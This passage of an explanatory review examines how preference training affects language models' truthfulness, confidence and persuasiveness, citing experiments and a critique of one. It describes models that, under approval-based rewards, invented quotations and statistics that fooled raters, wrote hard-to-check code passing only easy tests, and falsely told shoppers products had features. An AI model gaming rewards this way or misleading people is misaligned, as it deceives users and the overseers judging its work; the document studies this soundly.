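After training on human preferences, TruthfulQA scores ranged from slightly lower to nine points higher, with an average gain of about three points across the five human datasets shown. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the starting score in every case. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference training is useful for truthfulness, following instructions and style, but weak at teaching a model new facts. This fits the view that preference training draws out what a model already knows.

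However, a model's MMLU score can stay stable even if the model has learned to add invented details to its prose, because the test only requires it to pick from a few options.

The largest gains came from data that models labelled, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the labels, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size. The closest comparison is between the versions of AlpacaFarm with human and GPT-4 choices. The gap was only 1.6 points, and the GPT-4 set was twice as large. Ivison and colleagues think it helps to score separate qualities of an answer and average the scores, as UltraFeedback and HelpSteer do, instead of asking for one overall judgement.

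The amount of data also mattered. Training on half a million comparisons based on upvotes from the Stack Exchange websites raised the TruthfulQA score to 67.4, but training on a sample of about 61,000 lowered it slightly, to 56.2. The full HH-RLHF dataset gave 65.6, and a sample of the same size gave 60.0. One would expect this if the labels slightly favour truth. But more examples also mean more training steps, so the larger datasets may simply have changed the model more.

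Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO gave better results overall, but its TruthfulQA scores were 2.5 points lower than DPO's on average, though the highest single score, 71.5, came from PPO with UltraFeedback.

The supervised stage had already raised the pretrained model's score by almost 24 points, from 32.7 to 56.6, while the best preference training added 15. In InstructGPT, however, nearly all of the gain in true and informative answers came from the preference stage. So the share of the gain that comes from each stage seems to vary between models.

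### A loss that began before reinforcement learning

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) obtained the opposite result in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, using the same Anthropic data that had given Tülu 2 a nine-point gain. They trained Pythia models, which are small open models meant for research, and tested them on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, usually with about five options.

| Model size (parameters) | Pretrained | Supervised | PPO | DPO |
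|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| 160 million | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| 410 million | 8.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| 2.8 billion | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| 6.9 billion | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

The largest model lost 13.7 points between pretraining and the end of PPO, 12.3 of them during supervised training. Reinforcement learning on human preferences therefore accounts for about a tenth of the loss. The pattern is similar for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which lost 26.6 points, 23.0 of them during supervised training.

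DPO lowered scores less than PPO did at every model size. It isn't clear that DPO reversed any of the loss from supervised training, because its scores are often much closer to the pretrained model's than to the supervised model's, so it may have started from the pretrained model. At 2.8 billion parameters, for example, DPO would have had to regain 20 points if it had started from the supervised model.

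Part of the decline may come from models failing to answer in the required form, not from becoming less truthful. Guessing among five options gives a score of about 20%, and the three smallest models scored far below that even before training. A model that scores 0% on 817 questions is almost certainly making this kind of error. Training on conversations may have made the problem worse by teaching the models to chat instead of choosing an option. The largest model stayed above chance, so its decline is stronger evidence of lost truthfulness, though format errors may explain some of it.

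Li and colleagues suggest that the models became less truthful because the preference data contained little about truthfulness. That can't be the whole explanation if the same data made Tülu 2 more truthful. The starting model probably matters too. Tülu 2 was larger, was built on a stronger base model and had already learned to answer questions, while the Pythia models had to learn to hold a conversation from the preference data.

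### How longer answers added false facts

Lin and colleagues followed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 through training and counted the true and false claims in its biographies of 183 people. Their supervised stage used 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The last row shows Meta's own chat model, which started from the same pretrained model but was trained differently.

| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Precision |
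|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, shown five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

Supervised training added a net 5.8 true claims and 13.3 false ones per biography, and DPO added a further 3.5 true and 8.2 false. Only about 30% of the net additions at each stage were true. Precision doesn't measure the increase in the number of true claims.

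Accuracy depended heavily on how much the model had learned about the person. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the model after DPO wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actor Marianne McAndrew that got many facts wrong. All of their models wrote detailed and mostly correct answers about the better-known Ji Sung.

For the preference stage, the evidence of harm is limited mainly to biographies. On 241 fact-based instructions from AlpacaEval, DPO raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6%. On a third set of 141 prompts, average precision fell from 54.4% to 52.9%, although the model added about seven true claims per answer and only one false one. (Precision here is an average over answers, so it can fall even when the total share of true claims rises.)

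Another reason not to blame human raters for the DPO result is that the experiment didn't use any. The preferences came from the supervised model's scores of its own answers. The experiment shows that rewarding helpful, detailed answers can increase falsehoods. Human raters often reward the same qualities, as the data on length suggest, so they may well cause the same problem. Llama 2-Chat is closer to ordinary RLHF because Meta used human comparisons, but Lin and colleagues could not separate the effect of these comparisons from that of Meta's supervised data.

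### When the more accurate answer makes the model worse

In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues found that training a model on answers more accurate than its own can make it less accurate. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 retrieved documents, which raised the precision of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained copies of the model to write without documents.

A copy of the model trained to imitate biographies written from memory reached 37.9% precision, the share of its claims that were true. A copy trained to imitate the better, document-based biographies reached only 35.7%. The researchers then used DPO to train the second copy to prefer the document-based biographies to those written from memory. Its precision fell to 23.5%, as it made slightly fewer true claims and nearly 50% more false ones.

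They attribute this to the documents containing facts the model had never learned, as some human demonstrations do. When tested, the model produced the same kind of detail about other people and made much of it up.

Better raters may not be enough. The preferred biographies were more accurate on average, so a perfectly reliable rater would usually have chosen them too. Whether a correct choice helps also depends on where the answers came from. InstructGPT's labellers mostly compared answers from OpenAI's supervised models, which limits how much the preferred answer can contain that is unfamiliar to the model being trained. A dataset that includes answers from other, more knowledgeable models carries a greater risk of introducing unfamiliar material. Lin and colleagues got better results when the model itself wrote both answers and an automatic fact check chose between them.

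### Error rates of current models

Developers' figures show improvement over the past two years, though not with every release. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini gave false information in 48% of its answers on PersonQA, an internal test with questions about people, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. That was three times the rate of o1, an earlier model. Some decline was to be expected because o4-mini is a small model, but the larger o3 also did worse than o1.

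OpenAI later began reporting its models' errors on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, using an AI system with web access to grade the answers. The news site Aigazine gives figures from OpenAI's late-2025 report on GPT-5.2.

| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
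| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rate per answer is six to seven times the rate per claim because an answer contains many claims, and an answer with even one mistake counts as wrong. Both rates are far below o4-mini's 48%, but the difference doesn't measure progress, because ordinary conversations are much easier than a test built to find errors. GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5 on both measures.

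The most recent comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI had its newer models respond to conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported error. The difference was greatest when the models had little time to reason.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. The selection may also favour Astra, the newer model, because the conversations are ones that earlier models got wrong. A predecessor that shares those models' mistakes will do badly on them even if it makes no more errors than Astra elsewhere.

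Longer answers still complicate the measurement. Extra detail lowered precision on biographies, but it raises scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, before any adjustment for length. The test gives points for meeting a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI now subtracts points for answers of more than 2,000 characters, which lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7.

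It is hard to tell how much human preferences contributed to these results. OpenAI's summary of Astra's training mentions large and varied datasets, filtering, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. It does not mention preference comparisons, though OpenAI may still use them. Lambert's textbook, also from 2026, still treats them as a standard stage of training. People's judgements do affect testing, since users' reports determine which conversations OpenAI checks. A report that a particular statement is false is also more informative about facts than a vote for the better of two answers.

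### Why one ingredient can't take the credit

When a company replaces one chatbot with another, it usually changes several things at once. The new model may have a larger or better pretrained base, different demonstrations, new preference data, more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and more time to reason. It may also search the web. If the developer publishes only the final error rate, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to an improvement.

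Publishing a score after each training stage would help, but it wouldn't fully show how much training on human preferences improves accuracy, because the effect of one stage depends on the others. RLHF raised InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers by 48 points, but it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and might have achieved much less without that. Tülu 2 gained nine points after training on Anthropic's comparisons and Pythia gained none, so neither result measures the effect of human preferences in general.

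A better test would train three copies of one supervised model on the same prompts and answers. The first would learn from human choices between the answers, the second from choices based on checked facts, and the third from random choices. The third copy would show how much of any change in accuracy comes from the extra training itself. Each copy would then need to be tested on misconceptions, short factual questions and long answers, since a gain on one can accompany a loss on another. Researchers can do this with open models, but only the developers of the largest commercial models have the intermediate versions and data needed to test those models.

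## Does preference training teach models to admit ignorance or to guess?

Reward could teach a model to say "I don't know" at the right times, but only if raters catch most false answers and don't penalise it for admitting ignorance. In the preference data that researchers have examined, raters slightly disfavour answers that express doubt, and reward models can score such answers much lower. Preference-trained models often express more confidence than their accuracy justifies, both in their wording and in the probabilities they assign to their answers.

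### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, argued in a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, that reinforcement learning can reduce made-up answers in a way that imitation can't. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* dates the lecture to 19 April 2023. In his main example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a training question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the human-written answer is *Solo*. If the model read about the film in pretraining, it learns from this to answer with what it knows, but if it didn't, it learns to make up a title. The person writing the answer can't tell which of these the model will learn, because nobody has a list of what it knows.

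Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it does no harm if the model only memorises this one title, but if it generalises, it learns to make things up. Imitating another model's "I don't know" can have the opposite effect, teaching a model to withhold facts it knows.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Invented answers are usually wrong and earn low scores, so the model should learn to rely on its knowledge or abstain. Schulman proposes using demonstrations to show the model how to express doubt and reward to teach it when to do so. The demonstrations are necessary because training can't reward an "I don't know" that the model never produces. Goldberg warns that either method may lead a model to abstain too often.

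The biography experiment by Lin and colleagues supports the part of Goldberg's argument about imitation, but the part about reward is harder to support. A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out that InstructGPT made up more information after RLHF than the supervised model did. That is a fair challenge, but those figures come from tasks such as summarising, whereas Goldberg's argument is about questions a model has to answer from memory.

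Schulman had his own reservations about RLHF, according to The Decoder. He noted that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer is better but gives no good signal of how much better, and that raters often lack the information to verify a claim. He said RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". The abstract of another of his talks, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the result developers want and the one they get.

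### When guessing pays

A simple example shows how much the argument depends on raters. Suppose an answer that the rater accepts earns 1, an error that the rater catches earns −1, and "I don't know" earns 0. The model's answer is right with probability $p$. Raters accept every true answer, catch a share $c$ of the false ones and accept the rest. The expected reward for answering is then

$$p + (1-p)\left[(1-c) - c\right] = 1 - 2c(1-p)$$

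Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{2c}$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if raters dislike abstention, so that "I don't know" earns −0.5.

| Share of errors that raters catch | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | The same, if raters dislike abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | Guessing always pays |

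If raters catch fewer than half of the errors, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know", even when its guess is sure to be wrong. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues seem to have caught about a fifth of the faulty answers. At that rate, a guess that is sure to be wrong scores 0.6 on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

Preference comparisons give the same thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on the exact scores. Suppose a rater compares a guess with "I don't know" and picks the guess unless they catch an error in it. The guess wins with probability $1 - c(1-p)$, which is above one half exactly when $p$ is above the threshold. This also illustrates Schulman's point about rankings. A developer may want a medical assistant to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. But if a guess is right 60% of the time, even raters who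 catch every error will prefer it to an abstention 60% of the time. Unless the reward model can distinguish the right guesses from the wrong ones, it will learn to score guessing above abstaining on such questions.

With direct scores, a developer can make up for missed errors by penalizing caught ones more. If a caught error loses $k$ points instead of one, the threshold becomes $1 - 1/[c(1+k)]$. When raters catch only half of the errors ($c = 0.5$), a penalty of 3 points brings the threshold back to 50%.

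The example assumes that raters never reject a true answer. If they reject true answers as often as they accept false ones, and do so less than half the time, the threshold stays at 50%. Raters encourage guessing when they let errors through but seldom reject true answers. The example also assumes that the model can usefully estimate its chance of being right, and that its wording doesn't affect the rater. In practice, a model can choose its wording, and crowdworkers noticed errors least often in assertive answers, so a confident guess may earn a reward when a cautious one wouldn't.

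### Do raters treat doubt as neutral?

The assumption that abstaining earns a neutral score looks doubtful. In Hosking and colleagues' regression, refusals lowered crowdworkers' scores more than any other fault, although refusing a request is not quite the same as admitting ignorance.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") and certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). Doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and certainty in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. So raters preferred plain statements to either. When they compared a doubtful text with a certain one, they tended to choose the certain one.

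A plain statement conveys confidence even without expressions of certainty. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a model's reply. Participants chose to rely on the model nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with a plain "The answer is", about as often as when it expressed certainty. When the reply expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. These users treated doubt as a useful warning, although raters scored replies that expressed it slightly lower.

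Chosen and rejected texts differ only slightly in how much they hedge, and some of that difference may be justified. Zhou and colleagues did not control for accuracy, so a hedged answer may lose because it is wrong or vague. When they prompted nine chat models from 2023 to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. One of the four preference datasets was also synthetic.

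An open reward model trained on these datasets showed much stronger preferences than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it 183 questions about capitals, with replies that were again only opening phrases. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and doubtful openings means that raters would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time, but the data showed only a slight preference. Incomplete replies are unusual inputs for a reward model, so the exact scores may not carry over to full answers. But the pattern resembles the one for length, where a reward model turned a mild human preference into a strong one.

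### What trained models say about their confidence

Models trained against such rewards seem to express less doubt. Zhou and colleagues compared the base GPT-3 model with a supervised fine-tuned version and an RLHF version. The base and supervised fine-tuned models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, though that comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

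Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. They compared two open models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. The supervised versions gave a fairly wide range of ratings, but after preference training most ratings were near the top of the scale.

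They then tested whether reward models could be the cause. They took pairs of answers that already had a preference label and attached random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two answers were identical apart from the score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, even if the original label had rejected that answer. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

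This is good evidence that the reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. It's less clear how they learned to do this, because preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores. They may have generalised from confident wording, or from the fact that people seldom attach a confidence score of 2 out of 10 to a good answer.

As a remedy, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. With this reward model, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school maths problems was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. The method needs no new labels, but it assumes that the chosen answer is right. If raters chose a polished falsehood, the reward model would learn to favour high confidence in it.

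### Confidence in the probabilities

A model may estimate its chances of being right accurately and still never express doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the answers shows that the model doesn't know, but a user who asks only once won't see it.

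For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read a model's confidence from the probability it gives to each answer letter. By this measure, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward. GPT-4 kept some of its calibration if *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested the released model, as seems likely. On US medical licensing exam questions where GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar level of confidence.

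Free-form answers need a different measure of confidence, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many chat models were overconfident.

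In one comparison, Mistral 7B was fairly well calibrated as a base model and after supervised fine-tuning, but clearly not once DPO was then added. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If a base model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it can lower its loss by becoming less confident, so pretraining tends to close the gap. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss. Preference training doesn't, so nothing in it corrects a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

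For example, if a model gives its most common answer to a question in 70% of samples and training triples the odds of that answer, the model will then give it in 87.5% of samples. Such answers may still be right only 70% of the time.

This can happen without careless human raters. GPT-4 labelled the comparisons for both the DPO version of Mistral and the DPO model that Leng and colleagues tested.

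The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested chat models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), later work found that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. If so, part of the overconfidence depends on how developers ask the question, and they may get a better confidence estimate by having the model judge its answer as if someone else had written it.

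### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks, as well as raters, can reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that a calibrated base model will inevitably make some errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

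"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

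Raters could make the same mistake. The table shows these results scored as in the example above, assuming that raters treat abstention as neutral.

| Share of errors that raters catch | GPT-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −4 | −51 |
| 75% | 9 | −13.5 |
| 50% | 22 | 24 |
| 20% | 37.6 | 69 |

The ranking changes when raters catch about 52% of errors. Below that rate, they would favor the model that guesses, and its lead would grow as they caught fewer errors.

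The argument about benchmarks is a convincing account of incentives, but it doesn't measure their effect. Benchmarks usually influence a model indirectly, through developers who choose among training methods and versions partly by benchmark scores. GPT-5-thinking-mini also shows that a developer can make a model abstain far more often while most benchmarks still reward guessing. OpenAI's figures don't separate the effects of different parts of the training, so we can't tell from them whether human preferences helped or hindered this change.

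Research from 2026 supports Schulman's view that reward can teach abstention, but it replaces the rater with an automatic check. *TruthRL* rewards correct answers, penalises false ones and accepts "I don't know" when the model is uncertain. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made a model abstain more often on unanswerable questions and answer the answerable ones slightly more accurately, though needless refusals rose slightly compared with supervised training alone.

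Recent evidence is scarcer for ordinary post-training of the largest commercial models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, from September 2026, still concludes that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, but the evidence it cites is OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

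## Does training for approval make false answers more convincing?

Training for approval can make false answers more convincing, but researchers disagree about how much this happens in ordinary RLHF. In the best-known experiment, people accepted many more wrong answers from the model after it was trained than before. Critics later found that in half of that experiment, the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and that similar training made a model with better information more accurate. Approval from users and customers may be riskier to train on than approval from paid annotators, because users and customers often approve an answer before they find out whether it was right.

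### An experiment with known answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people judge a model's answers less accurately after the model is trained with RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what raters approved with what was correct.

In the question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received a question about a long passage, along with two possible answers. It had to choose one and write an argument for it. The wrong answer was the one that had fooled the most people in earlier tests. Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

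In the programming task, another model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate raters. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest benchmark tests for its problem. Raters' verdicts correlated with the rule (0.59) almost as strongly as with another rater's verdicts (0.63), and more strongly than with actual correctness (0.49).

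People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. The 35 people who judged answers about a passage had experience in reading and answering such questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten who judged programs were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

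| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't have happened because training removed the errors that were easiest to spot.

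It is possible to work out roughly where the extra approval went. Raters make a mistake when they approve a wrong output or reject a right one. Let $A$ be the share of outputs that raters approve, $E$ the share they misjudge and $C$ the share that are correct. The share of all outputs that are wrong but approved then changes by

$$\frac{\Delta A + \Delta E - \Delta C}{2}$$

Assuming correctness did not change, this share rose by 10.8 points with the reward based on verdicts, 8.4 points with the one based on Arena votes, and about 14 points for programs. Nearly all of the added approval therefore went to wrong outputs. With the reward based on verdicts, raters' approval of right answers fell by about 5 points, and their judgments were worse than chance overall.

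Raters used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters making more mistakes with the trained model, depending on the setup. But three minutes is far too little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people around a quarter of an hour.

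Wen and colleagues read the model's outputs from before and after training. Before training, the model often undermined its wrong answers, for example by arguing first for option A and then for option B. After training, its arguments were more consistent. Both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more plausible. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations containing economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

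The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. This result is expected when a model is rewarded for passing easy tests, because raters also write easy tests. But training did not use the raters' own tests, so what the model learned carried over to new ones.

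Wen and colleagues also trained both models with rewards based on actual correctness. The models became more accurate, and raters accepted far fewer of their wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### What the model could not read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in the code for the question-answering task. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that the shortened one contained too little information to settle the question in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. These judgments are probably fairly reliable,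 since GPT-4o could answer well over 90% of the questions from the full text.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was invented or recognise the right answer. It could still reward an argument for sounding right. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer itself.

Chandna and colleagues first ran the original setup with the reward model trained on Arena votes, and saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that their trained models each gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers. Even the original project's published model from before reinforcement learning answered B 88.5% of the time. Training seems to have mostly taught the model to argue for whichever letter it nearly always chose.

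They then gave both models the full passage. They replaced Llama 2, which can't process texts of that length, with Llama 3.1 8B, and required it to reason before answering. The reward model's new instructions also identified which quotations matched the passage word for word.

| Setup, with the general reward model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% | about 50% |
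| Rerun with full passages, newer model and reasoning first | 49% | 72% |

Chandna and colleagues tested how much the passages mattered by keeping the newer model and the reasoning but shortening the passages again and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the full text.

They report that reward hacking (raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure) had disappeared even with the short passages, meaning that accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This criterion for reward hacking is stricter than the original finding requires, because Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its reward rises could still be learning to argue more persuasively.

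Only human judgements can show whether training makes false answers more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Even with full passages, 28% of the answers were wrong after training, and nobody has measured how many of these errors raters would accept. Training could make a model right more often while making its remaining errors harder to notice.

The critique has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It reran only one of the three setups, partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. It did not separate the effects of the newer model and the reasoning. One of the original results is also hard to reconcile with its diagnosis, since accuracy did improve when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly. If those runs also used the shortened passages, the model had more to learn from than GPT-4o's verdicts imply.

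The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read solutions. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the reward was a rule that researchers wrote to imitate hurried raters, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about training on people's actual preferences.

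### Do real raters know any more?

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately kept the passage from the reward model to imitate people who can't check a long article in the time they have. They describe the trained models as model organisms, meaning models that researchers build to have a problem so that they can study it. They point out that they never rewarded, prompted or demonstrated deception of people. They defend the shortened passages by saying that many developers also have to cut texts because they lack the computing power of the largest companies.

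A rater with three minutes to judge an answer about a 15-minute text has little more information than a reward model without access to the text. Rating times in earlier studies also suggest that people often have too little time to check ordinary answers. The rerun, by contrast, gave the reward model the whole text with the genuine quotations marked. Its success is therefore good evidence for the already widely held view that feedback improves accuracy when the judge can check the answer.

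Their defence of shortening what the model could read is weaker, because raters' limits are no reason to hide the passage from the model. Developers who want accurate answers about a text would normally let the model read it. Still, chat assistants get questions they can't answer, such as a request for the biography of a little-known person, and the rater often can't check those answers either. The experiment resembles that situation, but the model also had to choose one of two answers and couldn't answer "I don't know".

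The original paper described its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and did not mention the shortened passages or the reward model's missing information. That description is hard to defend for question answering. Raters did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, so the human results still hold for those models. But the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is best read as an example of what can happen when neither the model nor the judge has the information needed to identify the correct answer, not as an estimate of what RLHF does to chat assistants in general.

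Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong this effect is when annotators give the approval. They consider users' approval a different case and say it has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial products.

### Approval before the outcome is known

Unlike most paid annotators, users judge answers to their own questions. They often hope for good news, and they rate the advice before acting on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how much this timing matters, using a shopping assistant as their main example.

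Liang and colleagues trained two shopping assistants, one on feedback that customers gave right after the conversation and the other on feedback they gave after learning more about what they had bought. In each conversation, the customer sees three products and needs a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant has a table of the products' features, but the customer can learn about them only by asking. Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customers in training, so the method with immediate feedback used no human preferences, although the paper calls it RLHF.

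For the test afterwards, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people, who each used one of the two assistants in ten shopping scenarios. The researchers scored the benefit to the customer as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one cheaply.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
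| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. The test did not include an untrained assistant, so we can't determine from it how much training on immediate feedback increased false claims.

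The same group measured this in a second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for truth. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest of the three products had the feature the customer wanted, before and after training on immediate feedback.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
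|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model had learned to say yes. To find out whether it had also lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and treated the probability it gave to each answer as its belief. They then calculated

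$$1 - |r|$$

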